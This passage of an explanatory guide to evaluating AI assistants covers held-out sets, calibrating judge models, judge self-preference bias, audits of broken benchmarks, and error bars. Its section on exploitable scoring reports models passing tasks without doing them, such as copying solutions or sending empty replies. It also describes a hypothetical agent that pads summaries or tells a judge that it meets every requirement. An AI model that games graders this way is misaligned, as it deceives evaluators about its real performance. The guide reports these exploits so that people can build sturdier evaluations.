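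To detect that, the manager needs a *held-out set*, which is a group of tasks that nobody uses while improving the assistant. Suppose she has 40 visible tasks and 20 held-out ones (the scores are illustrative):

| Version | Change | Visible tasks passed | Held-out tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 2 | Counts the 30 days from delivery | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
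| 3 | Refunds only the items the customer names | 33 of 40 (83%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 4 | Adds failed tasks to its instructions as examples | 37 of 40 (93%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 5 | Adds rules for particular products and phrases | 39 of 40 (98%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Versions 2 and 3 are real improvements, and both scores rise. After that, only the visible score rises. The drop from 16 to 14 held-out passes could be chance, but the gap between the visible score of 98% and the held-out score of 70% probably isn't. Someone who saw only the visible scores would release version 5.

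The manager shouldn't check the held-out score after every change, although the table's last column reports it that way. If she picked whichever version scored highest on the held-out tasks, she would start to overfit to them as well. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. An agent tried to make a small model safer and could test it on 338 questions as often as it liked. The model was tested on a separate set of 337 questions only after the agent had committed to its final version. Under this arrangement, the shop would run the 20 held-out tasks once, on the version it plans to release. If the result is disappointing, the manager can go back to the visible tasks, but she shouldn't show the coding assistant which held-out tasks failed.

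The held-out files also must be stored where the coding assistant can't open them. Closely related tasks should be in the same set. If the visible set has a task about a kettle delivered 30 days ago and the held-out set has one about a toaster delivered 30 days ago, an instruction written for one will probably help with the other, and the held-out score will look better than it should.

Repeated improvement against visible tests doesn't always lead to overfitting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents searched for training methods that would improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The strongest methods also reduced the targeted failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and in larger models. Optimising for several benchmarks together may have helped, because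 a trick that works on one benchmark is less likely to work on all of them.

A held-out set loses its value as people learn from its results, so the shop needs to replace it from time to time. Next month's conversations are a good source, since the coding assistant can't have written instructions for requests that customers haven't made yet. Once the shop has used the old held-out tasks for a release decision, it can add them to the visible suite.

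## Choosing graders and checking them against human judgement

A held-out set doesn't protect the shop from a bad grader, because the same grader scores both sets. The manager can use code, a judge model or a person to score each part of a refund task. The strengths and weaknesses in the table below follow Anthropic's comparison, and the last column applies them to the shop.

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | What it should score |
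|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap, same verdict every time | Rejects good answers in a form its author didn't expect | The refund record; whether the identity check came before the refund |
| Judge model | Copes with open-ended text | Costs more, varies between runs, needs checking against people | Whether the customer clearly agreed; whether a refusal is clearly explained |
| Person | Closest to the judgement the shop cares about | Slow and expensive | Examples for checking the judge; disputed or unfamiliar cases |

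Code should score everything it can. According to *AI Evals*, a code check needs only a few passing and failing examples for each rule, while a judge model needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. Some requirements need both, such as getting a customer's agreement before issuing a refund. A search for "yes" would miss a customer who writes "go ahead" and accept one who writes "yes, but only if I can keep the mugs". A judge model can decide whether the customer agreed, and code can check that the refund came afterwards.

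### Outcomes and paths

Grading the outcome is usually better than grading the path, because several sequences of steps can work equally well. In the kettle task, for example, the assistant can look up either the order or the policy first. The path matters when the rules cover how the assistant does the job, as with the identity check and the explicit yes. The path is also the only evidence of whether the assistant read a stranger's order.

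Graders should check these specific requirements and accept any path that meets them. The harness can still record the number of turns and failed tool calls to help explain failures, without making them conditions for passing.

### Building a judge for one failure

Missing handover summaries were the most common failure in the manager's random sample. Suppose a new instruction has fixed that, but some summaries still leave out details. Code can confirm that a summary exists, but deciding whether it is adequate takes judgement.

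Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each kind of failure, partly because a narrow judge is easier to align with human verdicts. The manager's criterion could be that an employee who reads the summary won't have to ask the customer to repeat anything she told the assistant. The judge gets the conversation and the summary, and returns a pass or a fail. It doesn't need the refund policy, and irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse.

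The judge should also be able to answer "unknown", for example when the customer showed the damage in a photo that the judge can't open. Otherwise it has to guess, and nobody can tell the guess from a verdict based on evidence. A person should settle the unknown cases. If nobody has time, the manager can report a range. With 150 passes, 30 fails and 20 unknowns, the judge's pass rate is between 75% and 85%. Leaving out the unknowns gives 83%, which is right only if they would pass as often as the others.

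*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure, divided into three sets. If the manager labels 200 summaries, she could use them like this:

1. She sets aside 40 as a source of examples for the judge's instructions.
2. She runs the judge on another 80, reads every disagreement with her own labels, and revises the instructions. This is the development set.
3. She keeps the last 80 for a single test after she has finished making changes.

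The test set should contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad summaries. If bad ones are rare, the researcher will have to search for them without using the judge, because the judge tends to find only the kinds of failure it already recognises.

### Pass or fail, or a score

The main argument for binary verdicts is that people apply scales inconsistently. Husain and Shankar point out that reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle value to avoid a hard decision. To track gradual progress, they suggest splitting a quality into separate pass/fail checks, such as one for each of five facts the answer should include.

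They also argue that scores need larger samples than pass-or-fail grades to reveal a difference. That can be true when scores are inconsistent, but a consistent score carries more information than a pass or fail. If scores follow a bell curve, converting them to pass or fail at the midpoint means a team needs about 57% more conversations to detect the same small improvement. Slater and colleagues' audits may be an example, since a ten-point scale showed a change in reward hacking that a yes-or-no grader missed.

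In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges matched the experts' combined label 89% and 92% of the time on two measures, but only 66.7% of the time on a five-level score. Nearly all the misses on that score were by one level, which has little effect on an average but matters if the pass mark falls between the two levels. Raters may also use only a small part of a scale. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average rank correlation between two experts' 1-to-5 scores was only 0.158, partly because nearly all the scores were close to the top.

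The range of a grading scale can affect how closely models' scores match people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The people and models agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. The study had no pass-or-fail condition and allowed fractional scores, so it doesn't show that fewer options are better.

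I'd use pass or fail for the handover summaries, because the employee either has to ask again or doesn't. A score makes more sense for something like warmth, which has no natural pass mark and where the shop wants to notice small changes.

### Criteria that change during grading

Criteria drift can affect the manager's labels, just as it affects error analysis. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners build checks for a model that picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool chose the version of each check that agreed best with their marks.

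Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of them also gave some bad marks only to be consistent with earlier ones.

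The sample was small and the sessions were short, so the study can't show whether participants' criteria would settle after a few more hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs.

When the manager changes her definition of an adequate summary, she should relabel the earlier examples so that she isn't tuning the judge to two standards at once. She should also label a new batch whenever the model behind the assistant changes.

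### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Suppose the manager passed 40 of the 80 test summaries and failed the other 40. The judge passes 38 of the 40 good ones and fails 24 of the 40 bad ones (illustrative numbers). Its two rates are:

true positive rate (TPR) = good summaries the judge passes / all good summaries = 38/40 = 0.95

true negative rate (TNR) = bad summaries the judge fails / all bad summaries = 24/40 = 0.60

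These rates are more informative than overall agreement. If 90% of summaries are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the manager 90% of the time, but its TNR is zero. "Positive" here means a pass, but in *AI Evals* it means that an error is present, so TPR and TNR are swapped there.

The rates show how the judge distorts the overall result. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge passes a share TPR of the good summaries and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones:

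observed = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

observed = θ × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

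Suppose the judge passes 880 of 1,100 new summaries, or 80%. The corrected rate is

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

The counts confirm this. If 800 summaries are good and 300 are bad, the judge passes 760 of the good ones and 120 of the bad ones, 880 in total. Swapping TPR and TNR would give 136%, which is obviously impossible, but with other numbers the same mistake could produce a plausible result.

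This judge overestimates the rate when the true rate is below about 89% and underestimates it above that. It also understates improvements, because a real gain of ten points raises the observed rate by only 5.5 points. The correction doesn't identify the 120 bad summaries that the judge passed, so the manager needs a better judge to catch them.

She estimated TPR and TNR from only 80 examples, so the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. If n is the number of summaries judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad labelled examples, then approximately

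variance of θ = [observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR × (1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR × (1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

This gives a 95% interval from about 60% to 85%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples, which changes the interval to about 61% to 89%. Treating the judge as perfect would give 78% to 82%, which is much too narrow and doesn't include the corrected rate of 73%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 80 labelled examples, so labelling more summaries would narrow the interval far more than having the judge score more.

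### Reusing a correction for another system

The correction becomes unstable as TPR + TNR approaches 1, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors. It can also be wrong when a team measures the judge's rates on one system and applies them to another.

Suppose the 73% belongs to version A of the assistant. Version B writes more polished summaries, but only 70% of them are adequate. The polish misleads the judge, so the judge's TNR on version B is 0.40, while its TPR is still 0.95. The judge therefore passes 84.5% of version B's summaries. Correcting that figure with the judge's rates on version A gives 81%, so version B looks eight points better than version A when it is about three points worse.

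Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models answering biology questions. For one judge he tested, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled and new sets, although Lee and colleagues show that the mix of good and bad answers can change. Fiedler's results show that these error rates can differ a lot between models, so the manager should label examples from both versions.

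He also tested an alternative, called PPI++, that was more stable with poor judges:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on new cases − judge's pass rate on labelled sample)

The number λ controls how much the judge contributes, and it shrinks towards zero when the judge's verdicts provide little information. This method needs a representative sample of each version's output, so the manager couldn't use her 80 test examples, half of which she had deliberately made bad.

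### Preference for a model's own outputs

Judges can also make different errors depending on who wrote the answer. Li and colleagues list earlier findings that judges favour longer answers, options later in a list, and fluency over accuracy. When a judge compares two answers, a team can reduce the effect of order by running the comparison in both orders and recording a tie if the winner changes.

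Many studies have found that model judges prefer their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on requirements that code can check, such as avoiding commas, so the correct verdicts were known. When an output failed a requirement, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own outputs as with others. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio probably compares very small error rates.

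The study found that this bias shifted scores by up to ten points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. The bias was measured against a majority vote of five judge models, not against doctors' verdicts. Five of the 12 judges graded their own outputs less generously than those of unrelated models.

Some apparent self-preference is uncertainty about which answer is better. A model tends to get hard questions wrong and is also likely to be unsure when judging answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. In their reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. But on one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior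 answers 43.5% of the time, and the comparison left about 23 percentage points of that unexplained.

Studies disagree on whether hiding the author's name reduces judges' preference for their own answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges didn't know the source, but labelling an item as the judge's own raised its score. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing the authors reduced the effect by only about 8%. The results may differ because Chae and colleagues had judges score selections, which, unlike medical answers, give no clues through writing style.

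Hiding names is easy, so the shop should do it anyway. *AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model as the assistant and the judge, if the judge agrees well with people on held-out examples. That seems reasonable for monitoring one assistant. But if the manager is choosing between models from two developers, a judge from either developer could bias the result, so she should measure the judge's error rates on both models.

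Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Voting also can't remove leniency that every judge shares. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges graded 50 answers more leniently than the stricter of two independent clinicians did.

Requiring every judge to pass an answer may work better than a majority vote when bad answers are getting through. If two judges each passed 95% of good answers (TPR) and rejected 60% of bad ones (TNR), and their errors were independent, requiring both to pass an answer would lower TPR to 90% and raise TNR to 84%. Real judges share some mistakes, so the gain in TNR would be smaller.

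### When experts disagree

A judge can't agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two employees each pass 90% of summaries and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

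Agreement between people is a more realistic target for a judge than a κ of 1. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human graders had an average κ of 0.801 with each other, and the judges it counted as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816. People agree less on harder distinctions, which lowers the target. For one label in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), κ was 0.54 between two people and 0.52 between the judge and a person, so a better judge model alone might not help much.

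A judge can agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports and agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If each expert is right with probability a and their errors are independent, two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.58 gives a = 0.70, so even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only 70% of the time. The judge's 68% is therefore close to the maximum, but it comes from only ten pairs of reports, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

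How a study handles unclear cases can also raise its agreement figures. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a judge grade agents one subgoal at a time and reported κ between 0.84 and 0.92, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge.

Mistakes in the human labels distort the judge's measured rates. If eight of the 40 summaries the manager failed were actually adequate, a perfect judge would pass those eight and appear to have a true negative rate of 0.80.

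For a small company, *AI Evals* recommends letting one expert set the standard. This avoids long arguments, but it doesn't show how consistent the labels are. To check this, the manager could ask an employee who receives the handovers to label 50 of the same summaries independently. The two can then discuss their disagreements, clarify the criterion and relabel the affected examples.

If people still can't agree, the criterion may not be suitable for an automatic score. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) left out one of its planned official measures, the soundness of an agent's plan for checking its explanation, because agreement was low both among people and between people and judges. The researchers still found the measure useful when they read individual cases.

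## Finding broken tasks and exploitable scoring

Even if a judge model agrees with the manager about every summary, a broken task may fail an assistant that did the job properly or pass one that didn't do it at all. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around these two errors. The first part covers whether agents can solve a task if, and only if, they have the ability it tests. The second covers whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded, and the third covers what builders should disclose, including known flaws.

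### Five checks

The manager can run the first three checks before any model attempts the tasks. She starts by rerunning every reference solution, including those that passed when she wrote them, because environments break over time. CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published scientific papers, had a task that became impossible to pass when the web address for its dataset stopped working.

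Next, she runs an agent that does nothing. In her 40-task plan, the correct ending is no refund in ten late requests, four failed identity checks and, say, four of the eight requests near the deadline. If the graders look only for refund records, an agent that never replies passes these 18 tasks, or 45%. An agent that hands every customer to an employee also passes the eight handover tasks, for a total of 65%. τ-bench similarly counted empty responses as successes, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs CORE-Bench. Under Yao and colleagues' formula, an empty response scores 1 × 1 whenever the database should stay unchanged and the reply needs no particular information. The shop can fix this by requiring the assistant to tell the customer that it won't refund her, and why.

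The third check uses wrong solutions. Each script should break one rule and get everything else right, because a script with three mistakes may fail on one of them and hide the fact that no grader catches the other two. A second correct solution, written differently from the first, belongs in the same batch. For the cracked kettle, the results might look like this (illustrative):

| Script | Correct verdict | Graders' verdict | Fault in the graders |
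|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | None |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | None |
| Refunds the kettle twice | Fail | Pass | They look for a $40 refund but don't count refunds |
| Refunds without checking identity | Fail | Pass | They look only at the final database |
| Refunds correctly and writes "40 dollars" | Pass | Fail | They accept only "$40.00" |

A builder who stopped after the first two rows would think these graders were sound.

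Once models have attempted the suite, she looks first at the tasks that none of them solved. When a strong model fails a task in all of 100 trials, Anthropic treats this as a likely sign that the task is broken. Five trials would be much weaker evidence, because an agent that can solve a hard task 5% of the time will fail all five 77% of the time, but will fail all of 100 trials less than 1% of the time.

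The last check is to read transcripts of both passes and failures. A failure may be undeserved. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's time-horizon suite that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the graders required them to exceed it. As a result, models that stopped at the target failed and did worse than models that ignored it. Claude Opus 4.5 also failed a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the task's builders had foreseen.

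People have less reason to read the transcript of a pass than of a failure, so undeserved passes go unnoticed for longer. Reading a small random sample of passes is usually enough to find a common problem. If one pass in ten is undeserved, a random sample of 20 passes will include at least one undeserved pass 88% of the time.

### Audits of three well-known benchmarks

Between February and July 2026, two organisations published audits of benchmarks that developers had been using to compare leading models. People often quote the audits' results without their denominators, which differ a good deal.

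| Benchmark | Tasks | Reviewed closely | Faulty | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | At least 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | The whole set | 147 | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks that 93 developers screened for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. That figure doesn't apply to the other 362, which were easier for o3 and weren't reviewed again.

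In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description doesn't mention. In one of these cases, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the task describes only the third. Another 5.1% had other problems.

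A second correct solution, written by someone who has read only the description, would expose both of the main faults. The reference solution can't expose them because it is the original fix, which passes tests written by the same programmer.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passes on tasks that should be impossible therefore deserve as much attention as failures on easy ones.

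OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two parallel reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, coding agents ran the tests and examined the models' attempts several times, and the final decision went to a researcher, who judged 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken.

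Strict tests and incomplete descriptions turned up again, along with descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth fault, lenient tests, makes tasks easier instead of harder, because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The February audit was unlikely to find many of these, since it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no further review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it counts only tasks that reject correct work, while OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete work.

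FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by mathematicians and run by the research institute Epoch AI. In May, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, including 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier.

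Epoch AI calls the errors small but critical and gives no breakdown by kind. A small error can be critical because a model submits a single answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point or none. One slip in the question or the answer key is therefore enough to fail a correct solution. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version while the rankings stayed similar. This would be expected if most of the errors made every strong model lose the same points. The old scores ranked the models' mathematical ability reasonably well but understated how much mathematics they could do.

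### CORE-Bench and two causes of one jump

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. A week later, the same model scored 95% after changes to both the scaffold and the grading.

Anthropic gives only the combined change, so readers can't tell how much each cause contributed. According to the benchmark team's post, Opus 4.5 scored 78% under the original grading when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, replaced the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code. Fixing the grading then raised the score to 95%.

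| | Original grading | Repaired grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent scaffold | 42% | Not published |
| Claude Code scaffold | 78% | 95% |

In that order, the scaffold accounts for 36 points and the grading for 17. The split might be different in the other order, because a grading repair helps only an agent that gets far enough to give a correct answer. A result for the empty cell would show whether it is.

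The percentages on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, put some limits on that cell. They are all multiples of 1/45, so there were 45 tasks, and Opus 4.5 passed 19 with the old scaffold. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one. If none of the eight repairs had helped the old scaffold, it would have scored 19 out of 44, or 43%. If all eight had helped, it would have scored 27 out of 44, or 61%. The scaffold would then account for somewhere between 34 and 52 points, and the grading for at most 19. So the scaffold was probably the larger cause in either order, assuming that the same nine tasks were the only faulty ones. (The team's counts are off by one somewhere, since 35 passes plus eight would make 98% of 44 tasks, not 95%.)

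A scaffold that works better for one model may work worse for another. With CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% and Opus 4.5 scored 42%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Most of these figures come from a single run, but the 36-point gap with Claude Code is far too large to be due to chance.

The grading faults came from a rule that looked careful. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. With three runs, the standard formula is

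accepted range = mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ mean ± 5s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives exactly the same number every time, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. An agent that answered 96.12 when the stored value was 96.124991… therefore failed. The formula has the opposite problem when results vary a lot. Runs of 90, 95 and 100 would make any answer from about 70 to 120 acceptable. A builder can avoid both by setting a minimum and a maximum width for the range.

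These faults stayed hidden while agents were weak. When the team built the benchmark, the best score was about 20%, and few agents got far enough for rounding to affect their scores. Opus 4.5, by contrast, often solved tasks by correct methods that the team hadn't anticipated. The team concluded that automatic grading was good enough for about the first 80% of the benchmark, and that people had to check the rest by hand.

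Checking only the failures can only raise the score. The team reports no similar check of the 35 tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed. The leaderboard also shows the hand-checked 95.5% above other models' automatic scores, although some of those models may have lost points because of the same faults. A fair comparison would apply the repaired graders to every model's stored answers.

### Passing without doing the task

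Scoring is exploitable when a system can pass without doing the task, whether or not it intends to cheat. An assistant that says nothing to a customer who makes a late request gets the same undeserved pass as one that has worked out what the grader checks.

Exploits can raise a benchmark's scores without being visible in the averages, but simple arithmetic sometimes shows that something is wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105.

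Lenient tests explain part of this. The agents identified them as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). Neither number is large enough to explain all of it, so the model must also have passed some tasks with requirements missing from the description. It may have guessed them or seen the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

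Builders can look for exploits by having an agent try to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor examined a benchmark whose builders had done this for every task, as well as an average of three hours of human review. Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. Gabor read them and agreed that 13 had real problems. The two methods evidently find different faults, so a builder has reason to use both.

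For the refund suite, the manager could give an agent the assistant's tools and ask it to pass as many tasks as it can while breaking the policy. Suppose a task passes when the handover tool receives a summary of at least 50 words. The agent might send 50 words of apology. If a judge model reads the summary, the agent might add the claim that it meets every requirement. To fix these problems, the manager could have the judge compare the summary with the conversation, and keep the graders and expected endings where the agent can't read or change them.

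Evaluators should separately label trials in which the model exploited the scoring, because how they count these trials can change the conclusion, as it did with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Auditing tasks with models

Reviewing tasks by hand takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's February audit needed at least 828 reviews for 138 tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do much of this work with BenchGuard, a tool that looks for contradictions between the parts of a task.

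BenchGuard gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grading code and description of the environment in one prompt. The model first works out what the task requires, then traces the reference solution and grading code line by line, and looks for missing information and problems with files or software. It should ignore anything an agent could discover by opening the files, such as a column name, and report choices an agent couldn't guess, such as an unstated cut-off. Finally, it merges findings that a single repair would fix and gives its evidence and a confidence level for each one. Ordinary code also runs some simpler checks.

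The researchers first applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. The creators confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the agent must analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. In another, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grading code searches for the name "Foscarnet". The instructions and the code look reasonable when read separately, which may be why reviewers missed the mismatches.

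Those 12 cases show that BenchGuard finds real defects, but without an independent list of defects, we can't tell what share it finds. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test because experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks again and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues, then ran five models on the 50 tasks.

| Findings counted | Expert issues matched exactly |
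|---|---|
| From any of the five models | 20 of 24 |
| From at least two models | 15 of 24 |
| From at least three models | 11 of 24 |
| From Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 of 24 |

The five models together found 23 of the 24, including partial matches. A judge model decided what counted as a match. The researchers checked its exact matches by hand and found no mistakes, but two other judges would have counted only 19 and 17.

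The whole audit cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task, and took less than 12 minutes. The larger cost is sorting the results. The five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, of which 272 matched none of the experts' issues. The researchers sorted these by hand:

| Kind of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about the scoring, with no sign that it affects a result | 112 |
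| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the agent already receives | 44 |
| Fair clarification that wouldn't change a score | 44 |
| Probable contradiction that would change an answer | 24 |

About two-thirds of all the findings led to nothing that affects a score. The researchers dismissed these quickly, needing less than an hour for the whole set. The last 24 findings concerned problems in five tasks. In one, the reference solution silently leaves out two samples, which all five models reported and the experts had missed. In another, the grading code strips minus signs, so it treats an answer and its negative as the same. Nobody has yet confirmed that these five tasks are defective.

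Giving auditing models an agent's attempt as extra evidence helped most of them on ScienceAgentBench, where the attempts were complete programs. On BIXBench, where the attempts were short summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 11 exact matches to 16, but Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8.

Fixing defects may also change scores less than the number of defects suggests. After ScienceAgentBench released a corrected version, scores rose in four of the five published comparisons and fell in one, each by two percentage points or less.

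On this evidence, models can do the first search for broken tasks but can't be relied on to decide which tasks are broken. They are good at finding files that contradict each other but less dependable at judging what a specialist would take for granted. The one BIXBench issue that every model missed was an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio". In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents judged 49 fewer tasks broken than the engineers did and found less than half as many tasks with lenient tests. Epoch's first AI-assisted pass flagged a third of tasks, and Epoch expected some of those flags to be wrong, but its final count was 42%. However, experts who reviewed tasks without such tools had missed all these faults.

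Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair, because a repair changes what the task measures. If the instructions read "within 30 days" and the grader counts from delivery, a model can report the mismatch, but only the shop can decide which date it meant. Whenever a task's brief, policy text, reference script or graders change, the manager can have two or three models compare all four, then read the findings herself. After a repair, she should give the suite a new version number and rerun or rescore the current assistant before comparing it with the next one.

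## Deciding how many tasks and repeated runs are needed

Once the manager has repaired her suite, she wants to know whether the next version of the assistant is better than the current one. Suppose the current version passes 40 of 50 tasks, or 80%. Another 50 tasks, equally well written, would probably have given a different score. She needs to know how much the score could vary with the choice of tasks before she treats a later 84% as progress.

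*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a framework for deciding how many tasks and repeated runs are needed. It treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from all the tasks someone could have written for the same purpose, and estimates how much the average score would vary from sample to sample.

### The margin on one pass rate

Score each task 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the true pass rate. The variance of one score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

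standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks. The margin accounts for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the assistant's answers, but not for broken tasks. Correcting for a judge model's errors would widen it.

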